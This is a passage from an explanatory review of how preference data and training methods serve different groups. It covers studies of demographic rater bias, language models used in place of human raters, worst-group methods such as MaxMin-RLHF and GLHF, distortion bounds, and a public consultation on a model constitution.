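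The datasets differ in their raters, prompts, instructions and models, so varied candidate responses may not explain the weaker preference for agreement in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people may judge differently when the task focuses on values than when they vote for the better of two chatbots. They didn't train a model on Community Alignment, so they didn't test whether this weaker preference produces a less flattering assistant.

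### Results by education and country

In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained models on the English part of Community Alignment. To check how well a one-billion-parameter Llama model had learned each group's preferences, they measured the margin by which it made chosen responses more probable than rejected ones. Education groups with fewer comparisons tended to have smaller margins, which the overall average hid. Smaller margins don't prove that the model serves those groups worse, since their members may disagree more with one another. The result is still a concern for Community Alignment, because it includes so few people who left school early.

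Their remedy, MixDPO, relaxes DPO's assumption that everyone's preferences are equally strong. DPO multiplies the gap in reward between two responses by the same constant in every comparison. MixDPO lets this multiplier vary between comparisons and learns how widely it varies. This allows for people who care more or less about the same qualities, but not for people who want opposite things, as the religious and secular mourners do. Imai and colleagues report gains for separate groups only on PRISM, so it isn't clear whether the method helps the smaller groups in Community Alignment.

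The best country-level evidence comes from Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*. They trained one Llama 3.1 8B model on the choices of Community Alignment's Indian raters and another on those of its Brazilian raters, using only prompts the raters had written. They compared the models' answers to 900 dilemmas with each country's scores on nine cultural dimensions, such as assertiveness and respect for hierarchy. The Indian model moved moderately closer to India's profile, but the Brazilian model didn't move closer to Brazil's.

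One possible reason is that people within a country disagree so much that their combined choices contain little specific to the country, as the Meta survey would suggest. The target is also questionable, because the cultural scores come from surveys of middle managers.

Agarwal and colleagues had better results with their own dataset, PLURAL. They had language models turn the survey answers of 100 people per country, taken from an international values survey, into realistic prompts with a preferred and a rejected response. Training on this data reduced the average distance from a country's profile in all five countries, by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). But the trained models preserved only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles.

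In a blind comparison, 37 Indian and 35 Brazilian evaluators, most of them young men, saw responses from the PLURAL and Community Alignment models. The Indian evaluators picked PLURAL's as more typical of their country's values 62% of the time, and the Brazilian evaluators 52%, which is no different from chance. The evaluators didn't compare the Community Alignment model with the original Llama, so we don't know whether they would have noticed any improvement from training on that dataset.

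The evaluators also said which response better matched their own values, but Agarwal and colleagues reported only the answers about what was typical, because the samples were too small to represent each country's personal values. The difference between typical and personal values matters when judging how well a model serves people. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japan emphasizes harmony but that they personally care more about individual expression, so a more typically Japanese model might suit them less.

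Matching a country's average can also conflict with protecting people from harm. PLURAL includes preferences from survey respondents who think men should have more right to jobs than women. On gender equality, the trained models moved only slightly closer to the countries' scores, possibly because of Llama's existing safety training. If they had moved closer, a woman asking whether to apply for a promotion could have received advice that better reflected her country's views but was worse for her.

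## Language models used in place of human raters

Recruiting raters from every group a developer wants to hear from is slow and expensive. With AI feedback, a language model rates the responses instead. GPT-4 supplied the preference data for three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues tested. Some researchers also ask a model to answer as a member of a particular group, hoping it can stand in for raters they haven't recruited. Whether either approach is fair to a group depends on whose judgments the model reproduces.

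### How AI feedback works

In the simplest version, a developer gives a model a prompt, two responses and instructions for choosing between them. The model's choices become preference data, which the developer uses for training as it would use human choices. The instructions may contain a general principle, as in Anthropic's constitutional AI, or a rubric, which is a checklist for one prompt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost the same guidelines as the human raters, plus up to eight example comparisons.

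The main reason to use language models in place of human raters is price. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025, updated November 2026) estimates that one preference judgment costs $1 to $10 or more from a person and less than a cent from a leading model. At these prices, the roughly 100,000 comparisons that Christian and colleagues needed to mitigate a reward model's inherited values would cost at least $100,000 from people but under $1,000 from a model.

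By 2026, AI feedback had become a default method in published research, according to Lambert, though companies still treated human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some developers, including NVIDIA, combine AI and human feedback. Companies disclose so little about their raters that outsiders can't tell what share of a commercial assistant's preference data comes from models.

Lambert describes human data as high-noise and low-bias, and AI feedback as low-noise and high-bias. *TaP* (2025) reports a check of 300 prompts in which human raters agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time and models more than 90%. But consistent ratings can still be wrong. A model can repeat the same error 100,000 times, whereas people's errors partly cancel out when they differ.

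### Whose ratings does a model match?

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, September 2026) compared 23 open models with 971 human raters. The models had 4 to 70 billion parameters and came from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral, OLMo and Qwen families. Eleven were base models and 12 were tuned to follow instructions. They rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of workplace emails on a five-point scale.

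The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave each point on the scale and compared these probabilities with the distribution of each group's ratings. An average can hide differences between groups. For example, four men and four women gave one comment the same average rating for offensiveness, but all the men chose the second or third point, while two women chose the lowest, one the middle and one the highest.

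The similarity score works like the one Santurkar and colleagues used. On a five-point scale, moving all of a model's probability one step away from a group's ratings lowers the score by 0.25.

When the prompt included no demographic profile, all the base models and most of the tuned ones matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters. The average gap in match between White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for tuned ones. The gap for tuned models is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability one step further from Black raters' judgments. Across the three tasks combined, every model matched college-educated raters best. The average gap between men and women was less than 0.01.

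The sizes of these gaps are less reliable than their direction. Each text had only about six ratings, and often just one from a Black or Asian rater. When a group has a single rating, its whole distribution falls on one score, which is hard to match for a model that spreads its probability over several scores. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one random rating per group for each text, the gaps shrank and a few of the base models' gaps reversed, but every tuned model still matched White raters better than Black raters.

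The pattern also varied by task. On offensiveness, nine of the 12 tuned models matched White raters better than Black raters, and nine most closely matched people with a high-school education or less. Models therefore do not always rate like White college graduates.

### What happens when the prompt names a group

The researchers then added a profile with one or two characteristics, such as "Black", or "Black" and "woman". This improved the average match for 10 of the 11 base models. Among the tuned models, which developers would normally use as raters, it improved the match for five, made no difference for two and worsened it for five.

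That near-zero average combined opposite effects. Profiles brought the tuned models slightly closer to White raters, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree, but moved them away from Black and Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees. The loss was largest on offensiveness, at 0.074 for Black raters, 0.035 each for Asian raters and women, and 0.087 for Black women. On politeness, profiles did not move the models away from any minority group.

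The table shows why profiles can mislead on offensiveness. Ratings here run from 0 to 1.

| Group | How far its raters differed from the overall average | How far its profile shifted the tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |

Women's average offensiveness rating was almost the same as the average for all raters, but the models rated comments as more offensive when they answered as women. Occhipinti and colleagues call this a stereotype, which seems right. For Black raters, the models exaggerated a real difference by about half.

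The match with Black raters got worse probably because many of the tuned models had already rated the comments too high, so any further increase took them away from the people they were imitating. Exaggeration alone doesn't explain the worse match, because a model that started at the overall average, 0.052 below Black raters' average, and moved up by 0.080 would finish closer, at 0.028 above it. On politeness, the models started too low (0.38 against a human average of 0.58), so raising their ratings improved the match. But only five of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction the group really differed.

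Larger models matched raters better overall, but profiles didn't help them any more than they helped smaller models. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning causes the uneven effect, because base models improved for every group. But companies' tuned versions usually combine several training steps, so the comparison can't show which step is responsible.

### Which raters models resemble in content moderation

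Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, studied cases in which a model chose a label that no human rater had chosen. They had four small Llama and Qwen models label posts from four datasets about hate speech, violence, offensiveness and acceptability. They reduced each model's behavior in these cases to three numbers, did the same for each human rater in the offensiveness dataset, and identified the quarter of raters most similar to the model.

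If a model resembled every group equally, about 25% of each group would fall in that quarter. When Lai and colleagues built the models' profiles from the other three datasets, the share was about 22% for men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and 29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. These shares hardly changed from one model to another, so they suspect that pretraining data lacks Sub-Saharan perspectives.

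This evidence is weak. There were 169 young men in the Sub-Saharan group, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points, so the difference between 22% and 25% may be due to chance. Three numbers also give very little information about a model, so the method itself may be why the models' results look alike. When the researchers built the profiles from the same offensiveness dataset, the pattern changed, and the young Sub-Saharan men's share ranged from 13% to 27%, depending on the model.

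### Why more detail can make a model less accurate

Describing a rater by more characteristics might help when a single characteristic misleads a model. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of five to nine characteristics on five tasks, using five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. It measured agreement with human raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

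The full profile of eight characteristics never produced the highest agreement. Mistral's agreement on toxicity, for example, rose from 0.276 with no profile to 0.323 with the rater's LGBTQ status and political affiliation, then fell when more characteristics were added. Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that one to three characteristics work best, but there were many exceptions. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile, and adding race lowered Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252. The comparison also favors short profiles because eight characteristics form 56 sets of three but only one set of eight, so profiles of three have many more chances to score well by luck.

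The researchers suggest that including a rater's characteristic in the prompt helps when its subgroups respond to the same words in similar ways, as racial groups did on toxicity. Men and women responded to words in opposite ways on sentiment, and the researchers argue that no single profile can fit both. But the prompt includes the rater's gender, so opposite responses should make this information more useful. A likelier explanation is that the models haven't learned how the groups differ, and so do best when the groups are similar.

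Occhipinti and colleagues and Kamruzzaman and colleagues agree that a more detailed profile doesn't guarantee a better match, but the two studies aren't fully independent because they used the same source for their offensiveness and politeness ratings. They also appear to disagree about race. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that adding race to the profile improved one Qwen model's agreement on offensiveness from 0.205 to 0.256, while Occhipinti and colleagues found that it moved tuned models away from Black raters. Both findings can be true because Kamruzzaman and colleagues measured agreement across all raters, and several of their datasets contain mostly White raters, so a gain for White raters could outweigh a loss for Black raters.

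Lai and colleagues say pretraining explains which groups models resemble by default, while Occhipinti and colleagues say later tuning explains how models respond to profiles. Both explanations could be true, but neither study tested its explanation by changing how models were trained.

### Imitation or estimation?

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that both problems come from how models are trained. Online text rarely states its author's identity. When a text mentions blind people, for example, a sighted person may well have written it, so a model asked to speak as a blind person may repeat what outsiders think of blind people. Training also rewards the most likely answer, which hides disagreement within a group.

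One study compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people across 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. On questions about what life is like for a group, the models' answers for nonbinary people and people with impaired vision were usually closer to outsiders' imitations than to the group members' own answers. When asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see crowds at the border. The models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure.

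Such misportrayal is a representational harm if a developer treats the models' answers as the group's own. Even an accurate imitation would leave the group without a say. But Wang and colleagues found no such misportrayal when the models judged whether a text was toxic, a task closer to what raters do. They accept that replacing people may sometimes be reasonable there. The later losses on offensiveness suggest that it is less reasonable than they allow, at least for Black raters.

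*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence for using models in place of human raters. The researchers asked models to estimate what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic, instead of asking them to answer as a member of the group. At least 50 people from each group had rated each of the 120 comments, so the researchers could check the estimates. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings.

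This is possible because a few people are a poor guide to a large group. In simplified form:

Average squared error = bias² + variance / number of independent ratings

Suppose 60% of women would call a comment toxic. One woman's yes or no estimates that figure with a typical error of 49 percentage points. A model that is always 20 points off is more accurate than the average of five women's answers, but less accurate than the average of seven. Asking the model again doesn't reduce the error, because its bias stays the same.

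The models' advantage over human raters is limited to broad groups and small budgets. In a second dataset, one model's error grew as groups became more specific and was generally larger for less common racial groups. People were also better than most of the models at predicting which comments men and nonbinary people would judge differently. Amin and colleagues compared models with human raters only for gender groups, so they haven't shown that a model can replace a few Black raters.

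A small human sample can also correct a model's bias. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, have a model label a large set of comparisons as well as a smaller set that people have already judged. The difference between the two sets of labels on the smaller set provides an estimate of the model's error. They then train on:

Corrected loss = loss on AI labels − (loss with AI labels on the human-rated pairs − loss with human labels on those pairs)

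Suppose a model prefers the more formal response in 70% of 100,000 comparisons, while people prefer it in 50% of 1,000 similar ones. Combining the two sets gives 69.8%, so the human judgments barely change the result. Subtracting the 20-point difference from the model's 70% gives 50%. The full method also adjusts for differences between the responses in the two sets.

This method makes good use of scarce human data, but it corrects the model only toward the preferences of the people in the sample. If nine in ten of them are White, the result will mostly reflect White raters' preferences. Correcting for a particular group requires a sample from that group. Xia and colleagues didn't test the method on separate groups, and some of their experiments used models in place of human raters.

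### When the same model trains and grades

A biased rating model can do more damage if developers use it both to train an assistant and to evaluate it. Suppose 60% of a group prefers warm answers to brief ones, but the rating model chooses the brief answer 80% of the time. An assistant trained on those choices will give briefer answers. If the same model then grades the assistant, the assistant's score will go up, although most of the group likes it less.

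Using a different model as the grader helps only if it has different biases, and nearly all the models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested leaned toward White raters' judgments. Research cited in *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) finds that models favor responses from their own model family.

Several experiments on diverse values include part of this loop. For example, Ali and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as a grader, and Berber and Oğuztüzün ran a simulation in which Llama 3 filled every role. None of the three 2026 studies that examined which people models resemble trained an assistant on the models' ratings, so it isn't known how much of the bias would carry over or whether it would grow with each new model.

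### What to measure before replacing a group's raters

A developer who wants to use a model in place of Black raters, for example, still needs some Black raters to judge a sample of the developer's own prompts and candidate responses, because a model that estimates politeness well may fail on offensiveness. The developer can then compare the model's error for Black raters with its error for other groups, and with the error of a small panel of Black raters. The developer should also test the model with and without a profile, since the profile may make its estimates worse.

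If two groups agree on 90% of responses, a model can have high overall agreement with both while getting every disputed case wrong for one of them. The developer should therefore check the disputed cases separately, along with whether the errors mostly go in one direction and whether the model reproduces disagreement within each group. It should repeat these checks whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

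Passing these checks would show only that the model predicts Black raters' judgments. The developer would still need Black users to try the finished assistant.

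## Training for the worst-served group instead of the average

A developer who merges all raters' choices into a single reward can train a model that fails one group, even after recruiting raters from every group and recording their choices accurately. A choice between two responses shows which one a person preferred, but reveals little about how much the difference mattered to them.

### A fair vote for the wrong answer

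Suppose two groups of raters value responses A and B as follows.

| | Share of raters | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 70% | 2 | 1 | 0.731 |
| Group 2 | 30% | 0 | 3 | 0.047 |
| Everyone | 100% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.526 |

The probabilities come from the Bradley–Terry formula. Across both groups, raters choose A 52.6% of the time (0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047). A single reward model would therefore score A about 0.10 points higher than B, and training would favor A. But B has the higher average value, 1.6 compared with 1.4 for A. B is also better for whichever group is less satisfied, which gets a value of 1 from B and 0 from A.

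The vote goes wrong because a strong preference barely counts for more than a moderate one. If Group 2 preferred B by 6 points instead of 3, its members' probability of choosing B would rise only from 95.3% to 99.8%.

In this example, Response B has the higher average value whenever Group 2 makes up more than 25% of the population, but it wins the vote only when that share exceeds about 34%. Between those two figures, even a panel that matches the population exactly picks the response with the lower average value.

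Collecting more choices of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake, because raters who all valued A 0.10 points above B would also choose A 52.6% of the time, and for them A would be the right answer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can reliably rank responses by average value from anonymous choices, so the developer needs some information about who made the choices.

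### Raising the lowest reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed training a model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. They first proved what they call an impossibility result about training with one reward. It concerns the alignment gap, which is how much reward a group loses by getting the shared model instead of one trained only for that group:

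Alignment gap ≥ constant × ε × (1 − η)

Here η is the group's share of the raters, and ε measures how much its choices differ from those of other groups. The minimum loss is therefore larger for smaller or more distinctive groups. The published proof appears to drop a square, since its steps lead to (ε × (1 − η))². This value is smaller but still above zero, so the conclusion holds.

The result is a weaker criticism than its name suggests. When two groups want different things, no single model can be ideal for both, so a model trained by the new method will also fall short for at least one of them. The theorem doesn't show that this method divides the loss between the groups any better.

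The method doesn't require anyone to state their group:

1. The developer decides how many groups to look for and starts with one reward model for each.
2. An algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. The developer retrains each reward model on its own raters' choices, then repeats the assignment until it settles.
4. The developer trains the assistant with PPO. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the assistant to raise it.

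The assistant's training has this goal:

Maximize: (lowest average reward of any group) − c × (distance from the starting model)

The constant c sets how strongly training discourages large changes. Without this penalty, the method would rank B above A in the example. It could do better still by giving each response half the time, which is worth 1.5 to each group.

### What the experiments found

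In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive movie reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the two preferences don't conflict.

The larger test used Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 simulated raters with opposite tastes. For example, one group wanted answers that an elementary school student could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The algorithm sorted every simulated rater correctly after four rounds.

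A single reward model predicted one group's choices 70.4% of the time when the two groups were equal in size. When that group was outnumbered ten to one, accuracy fell to 42.0%, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers then trained assistants and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the trained assistant's answer better by each group's standard. The second group in each pair was the minority in the ten-to-one condition.

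| What the group wanted | One reward, equal groups | One reward, ten to one | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple answers | 56.0% | 55.1% | 57.5% |
| Expert answers | 52.0% | 45.1% | 60.0% |
| Concise answers | 53.7% | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| Informative answers | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| Friendly answers | 55.9% | 56.0% | 57.8% |
| Unfriendly answers | 52.6% | 45.0% | 55.6% |

MaxMin-RLHF beat the ten-to-one model by 10 to 15 points for the minority. But it seems to have learned from equal numbers of both groups, so the fairer comparison is with the equal-groups model. Its lead there was 0.8 to 8.0 points, which is smaller than the margin of error of about 14 points for a win rate based on 50 prompts. The experiment is therefore better evidence that outnumbering a group hurts it, which happened in all three pairs, than that MaxMin-RLHF beats balancing the data.

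Oddly, one assistant beat the original both for raters who wanted friendly answers and for raters who wanted unfriendly ones, so some of the gain was probably a general improvement in quality. Since GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the answers, the results can't show that any real minority was better served.

### Other ways to handle the disagreement

The example shows how the main approaches differ, if we ignore the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

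| What the model does | Value to Group 1 | Value to Group 2 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A (one merged reward) | 2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Always gives B (highest average) | 1 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Gives A half the time (highest minimum) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gives A 70% of the time (matches the share who prefer it) | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.46 |
| Gives each group its favorite (personalization) | 2 | 3 | 2.3 |

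**Group-robust DPO.** Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied the worst-group idea to DPO. Ordinary DPO minimizes the average penalty for predicting raters' choices badly. Their version minimizes the largest group's penalty, in the sense of the group with the highest average:

Minimize: the highest average DPO penalty of any group

Training gives more weight to groups that have had high penalties, with an adjustment so that small groups aren't disadvantaged. The developer must know each rater's group and include it in the prompt, so the model can also learn to answer groups differently.

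The researchers tested a close variant on Gemma 2B, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries, but they counted only each country's most popular answer as preferred, which erased disagreement within countries. A high penalty also doesn't always mean the model serves a group poorly. If a group's members split evenly on every pair, even the best model can't bring their average penalty below 0.69, so training could keep prioritizing that group without being able to lower its penalty further.

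**Matching the spread of views.** Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to give survey answers in the same proportions as Americans do. The penalty for each question was:

−Σ (share of people giving the answer) × log(model's probability of the answer)

This penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real shares. On questions held out from training, the average distance between the two was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the whole dataset. On open-ended questions from the game show *Family Feud*, the distance, measured on a different scale from 0 to 1, fell by only about 0.07, to 0.67. The tuned model also lost some of its creative ability.

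A model that matches the distribution of views in a population is useful for predicting a poll but less useful for giving advice, because each user gets a random draw from everyone's views. In the example, Group 2 would get its preferred answer only 30% of the time.

Personalization, which gives each group or person a different answer, does best in the table, but only because the model has information about who is asking and what they want. In practice, the gains have been smaller. In Kirk, Liu and colleagues' follow-up to PRISM, learning each person's preferences added little to the benefit of training on pooled ratings. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) steered models with profiles of people's values. In one of its better results, for religion, this raised the Phi-4 model's accuracy in predicting behavior from 44.5% to only 57.4%.

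Wu and Bodhwani point out that predicting what one user wants doesn't show that a system represents disagreement across a population. A model might personalize well for people who use it often and badly for everyone else. Some questions also call for a common answer. Shirali and colleagues cite cases where a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

### How far training can miss the average

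Even a developer who cares only about average satisfaction has reason to worry about merged preferences. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the possible shortfall as distortion:

Distortion = (highest average value a permitted model could provide) / (average value the trained model provides)

If distortion is 2, users get half of what they could have had. The researchers looked for the worst distortion that any population could produce, with values running from 0 to 1. They proved that when each person supplies one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below:

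(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

A higher β means people more reliably choose what they value more. The limit is about 1.08 when β is 1, and about 2.5 when β is 5.

For example, suppose β is 5 and a fifth of people strongly prefer response A, valuing it at 1 and every other response at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses A, while the majority only slightly prefers the others, so A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The other responses also tie with one another, so win rates don't distinguish A from the rest. Yet A's average value is 0.20, which is 2.5 times the 0.08 average of each other response.

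When β is large, the worst-case distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about β, twice this limit. The distortion can grow exponentially with β when training also keeps the model close to its starting point, as developers normally do. Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a model that, on average, no other permitted model would beat in more than half of comparisons.

A later analysis, which shares an author (Haghtalab) with the earlier paper, is more favorable to RLHF. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues found that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses raters compared and the responses the model would have produced before RLHF. Without that mismatch, a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best guarantee. Developers should therefore collect ratings on responses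 from the model they are about to train, rather than reuse ratings of another model's responses.

These are worst cases, and a typical population may lose much less. But pooling real opinions can also produce unstable rankings. Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 Pew survey questions to estimate how much different groups valued each answer, then calculated how the answers would rank under pooled comparisons. Changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons could change the ranking for 306 questions, and the top answer for 136, even with unlimited data.

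Low distortion wouldn't protect a minority either, because it concerns only the average.

### Why disagreement is hard to use

Shirali and colleagues found a surprising limit of direct alignment, the family of methods that includes DPO, even when the developer knows each rater's group. They considered a developer who has one member of every group judge each pair of responses. They looked for a consistent loss, a training penalty that leads to the model with the highest average value as the data grows.

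One such loss uses only the pairs on which every group agrees. In the example, if the two groups counted equally, both would choose A with probability 0.035 and both would choose B with probability 0.256. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second is −2, the sum of Group 1's one-point preference for A (+1) and Group 2's three-point preference for B (−3). The unanimous choices therefore correctly show that B has the higher average value. But the groups would disagree on the other 71% of pairs, which the developer would have to discard.

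The researchers proved that with four or more groups, every consistent loss must discard the pairs on which groups disagree. The proof assumes that choices follow Bradley–Terry and that the loss depends on the prompt and responses only through the model's probabilities. If ten groups were each evenly divided on every pair, their representatives would all agree on only about one pair in 500, and the rest would be discarded.

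This doesn't contradict Ali and colleagues' finding that keeping every rating reduced toxicity the most, because they measured results from a limited dataset, not whether training would eventually reach the highest average.

Developers can avoid the problem by training a reward model for each group, averaging their scores, and relabeling the pairs with the averages before running DPO. This uses all the data, but it is more complex than running DPO alone and requires enough ratings from each group to train a reward model.

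### Can a small group dictate the outcome?

Group size doesn't matter when the goal is to raise the lowest reward. Suppose Group 2 in the first example made up only 1% of users. Always giving A would produce an average reward of 1.98, but the method would still give each response half the time, lowering the average to 1.5. Of every 100 users, 99 would each lose 0.5 points so that one could gain 1.5.

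Whether that is fair depends on what the points represent. A small loss of convenience for everyone else may be worth it if the 1% use wheelchairs and response B mentions the exemptions they need, but it isn't worth it if the 1% enjoy insults aimed at another group. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI should follow people's aspirations rather than their flaws, proposes a non-negotiable minimum standard and accepts that it would rule out many of people's actual preferences. A developer could apply such a standard before looking for the worst-served group, though someone would still have to decide what it contains.

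Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst case may lower average performance, and suggest balancing the two. A simple version would be:

Goal = w × (lowest group value) + (1 − w) × (average value)

With Group 2 at 1%, the model would go back to always giving A if w were below about 0.24. The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of w open.

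Another objection is that choices don't reveal which group is worst off. Adding 5 to both of Group 2's values wouldn't change its choices. But Group 1 would then have the lower value whatever the model did, so the method would switch to always giving A. B would still have the highest average. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards avoids this kind of reversal.

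One reply is to measure how much each group loses compared with its own best outcome. Group 1 loses 1 point if it gets B, and Group 2 loses 3 points if it gets A. Adding a constant to all of a group's values doesn't change these losses, so minimizing the largest loss would protect Group 2 in both versions. This still assumes that a point means the same to both groups, which choices can't prove.

The developer also has to find the groups. The algorithm in MaxMin-RLHF sorted simulated raters perfectly, but those raters had followed opposite instructions. Real people in the same group often disagree, as the studies of toxic text and harmful images found, so the algorithm would probably sort them much less clearly. A developer who looks for two groups could also leave a small minority inside a larger one, where the average hides its losses. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference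 Averaging* (2026) supports keeping groups' preferences separate during reward learning, but leaves interpreting the groups an algorithm finds to later work.

### A test with coffee drinkers

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes GLHF, a method for serving several groups without letting one determine what the others get. GLHF keeps a separate mix of responses for each group. Each person's comparison updates the mix for every group they belong to, and someone who belongs to several groups gets a weighted blend of those groups' mixes. With enough data, and if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole.

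Adding more groups requires only slightly more data, but small groups require much more. A developer needs about ten times as many raters overall to get equally accurate results for a group that makes up 1% of the population as for one that makes up 10%.

The October 2026 study tested the method on real ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The researchers turned each training participant's ratings into a single choice between two coffees and trained on those choices. They then used other participants' ratings to measure the results for the whole population and for groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home.

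| Method | Average distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 |
| Picking a coffee at random | 1.12 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

A distortion of 1.28 means the worst-served group got about 78% of the satisfaction its own best fixed mix of coffees would have provided, compared with about 93% at 1.08. Compared with random picking, both methods that ignored groups raised average satisfaction but made several groups worse off. This is direct evidence, from people's own ratings, that learning from everyone's preferences together can serve some groups worse than not learning at all.

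The advantage over random picking was small, though, and the researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the data, so other groups might show less difference. Choosing among four coffees is also much simpler than choosing among the many answers a chatbot can give. In a second test, which used answers to "Why is the sky blue?", the worst group's distortion was 1.07 under GLHF and 1.36 under Nash learning, but the ratings came from Claude Haiku 4.5 playing different kinds of people.

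The closest test with real chatbot users remains Khalaf and colleagues' lottery, which chose among finished models instead of training a new one.

GLHF also needs information about a user's groups when it answers. An account may record someone's age or language, but a question about car-free streets doesn't show whether the person asking has trouble walking.

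## Public consultation on the rules a model follows

Some models learn from written rules as well as from people's ratings. In constitutional AI, a kind of AI feedback, the rules are principles such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive". Whoever writes the principles can build a narrow outlook into the model. *Desired behaviors*, a study of ethics in machine learning, traces three common criteria (helpful, honest and harmless) to a 2021 paper by Anthropic, which chose them partly because they were "simple and memorable". OpenAI and DeepMind then adopted them with small changes.

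Anthropic in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025 each asked about 1,000 members of the public how their models should behave.

### A constitution by vote

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the first consultation, which Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project. They recruited 1,002 US adults who were representative in age, gender, income and location, but the survey company couldn't balance the sample by race. Participants had to say that they had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so this requirement probably excluded many people who would later encounter AI without seeking it out.

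The process had five steps:

1. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements on Polis, an online platform for group discussion. The researchers wrote 21 statements to get things started.
2. After 30 votes, participants could add statements of their own. The researchers removed duplicates and any that were nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275.
3. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. One was nearly twice as large as the other.
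4. The researchers scored each statement by its support in both groups. They kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.
5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which produced 75 principles. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The score in the fourth step was:

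Score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Multiplying the shares makes it hard for the larger group to pass a statement alone. If 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, it would have about 72% support overall but would score only 0.29, well below the eventual cutoff of 0.723. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed because the groups disagreed about them.

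### How it differed from Anthropic's rules

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and presenting every side of an issue. It also included a principle that responses should be accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's did not specifically mention. Participants raised this themselves, since none of the researchers' 21 starting statements mentioned disability.

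But the public constitution left out some protections. It has no principles about not offending people from non-Western or less wealthy countries, while Anthropic's had four. The researchers' starting statements included one about respecting non-Western perspectives and another about prioritizing the needs of marginalized communities, but neither is among the 75 principles. All the voters lived in the United States, and most of the people Anthropic's four principles protect live elsewhere.

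### Was the public's model less biased?

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human feedback on helpfulness. They then had American crowdworkers compare the models in conversation and used the Elo rating system, best known from chess, to turn the workers' choices into scores.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
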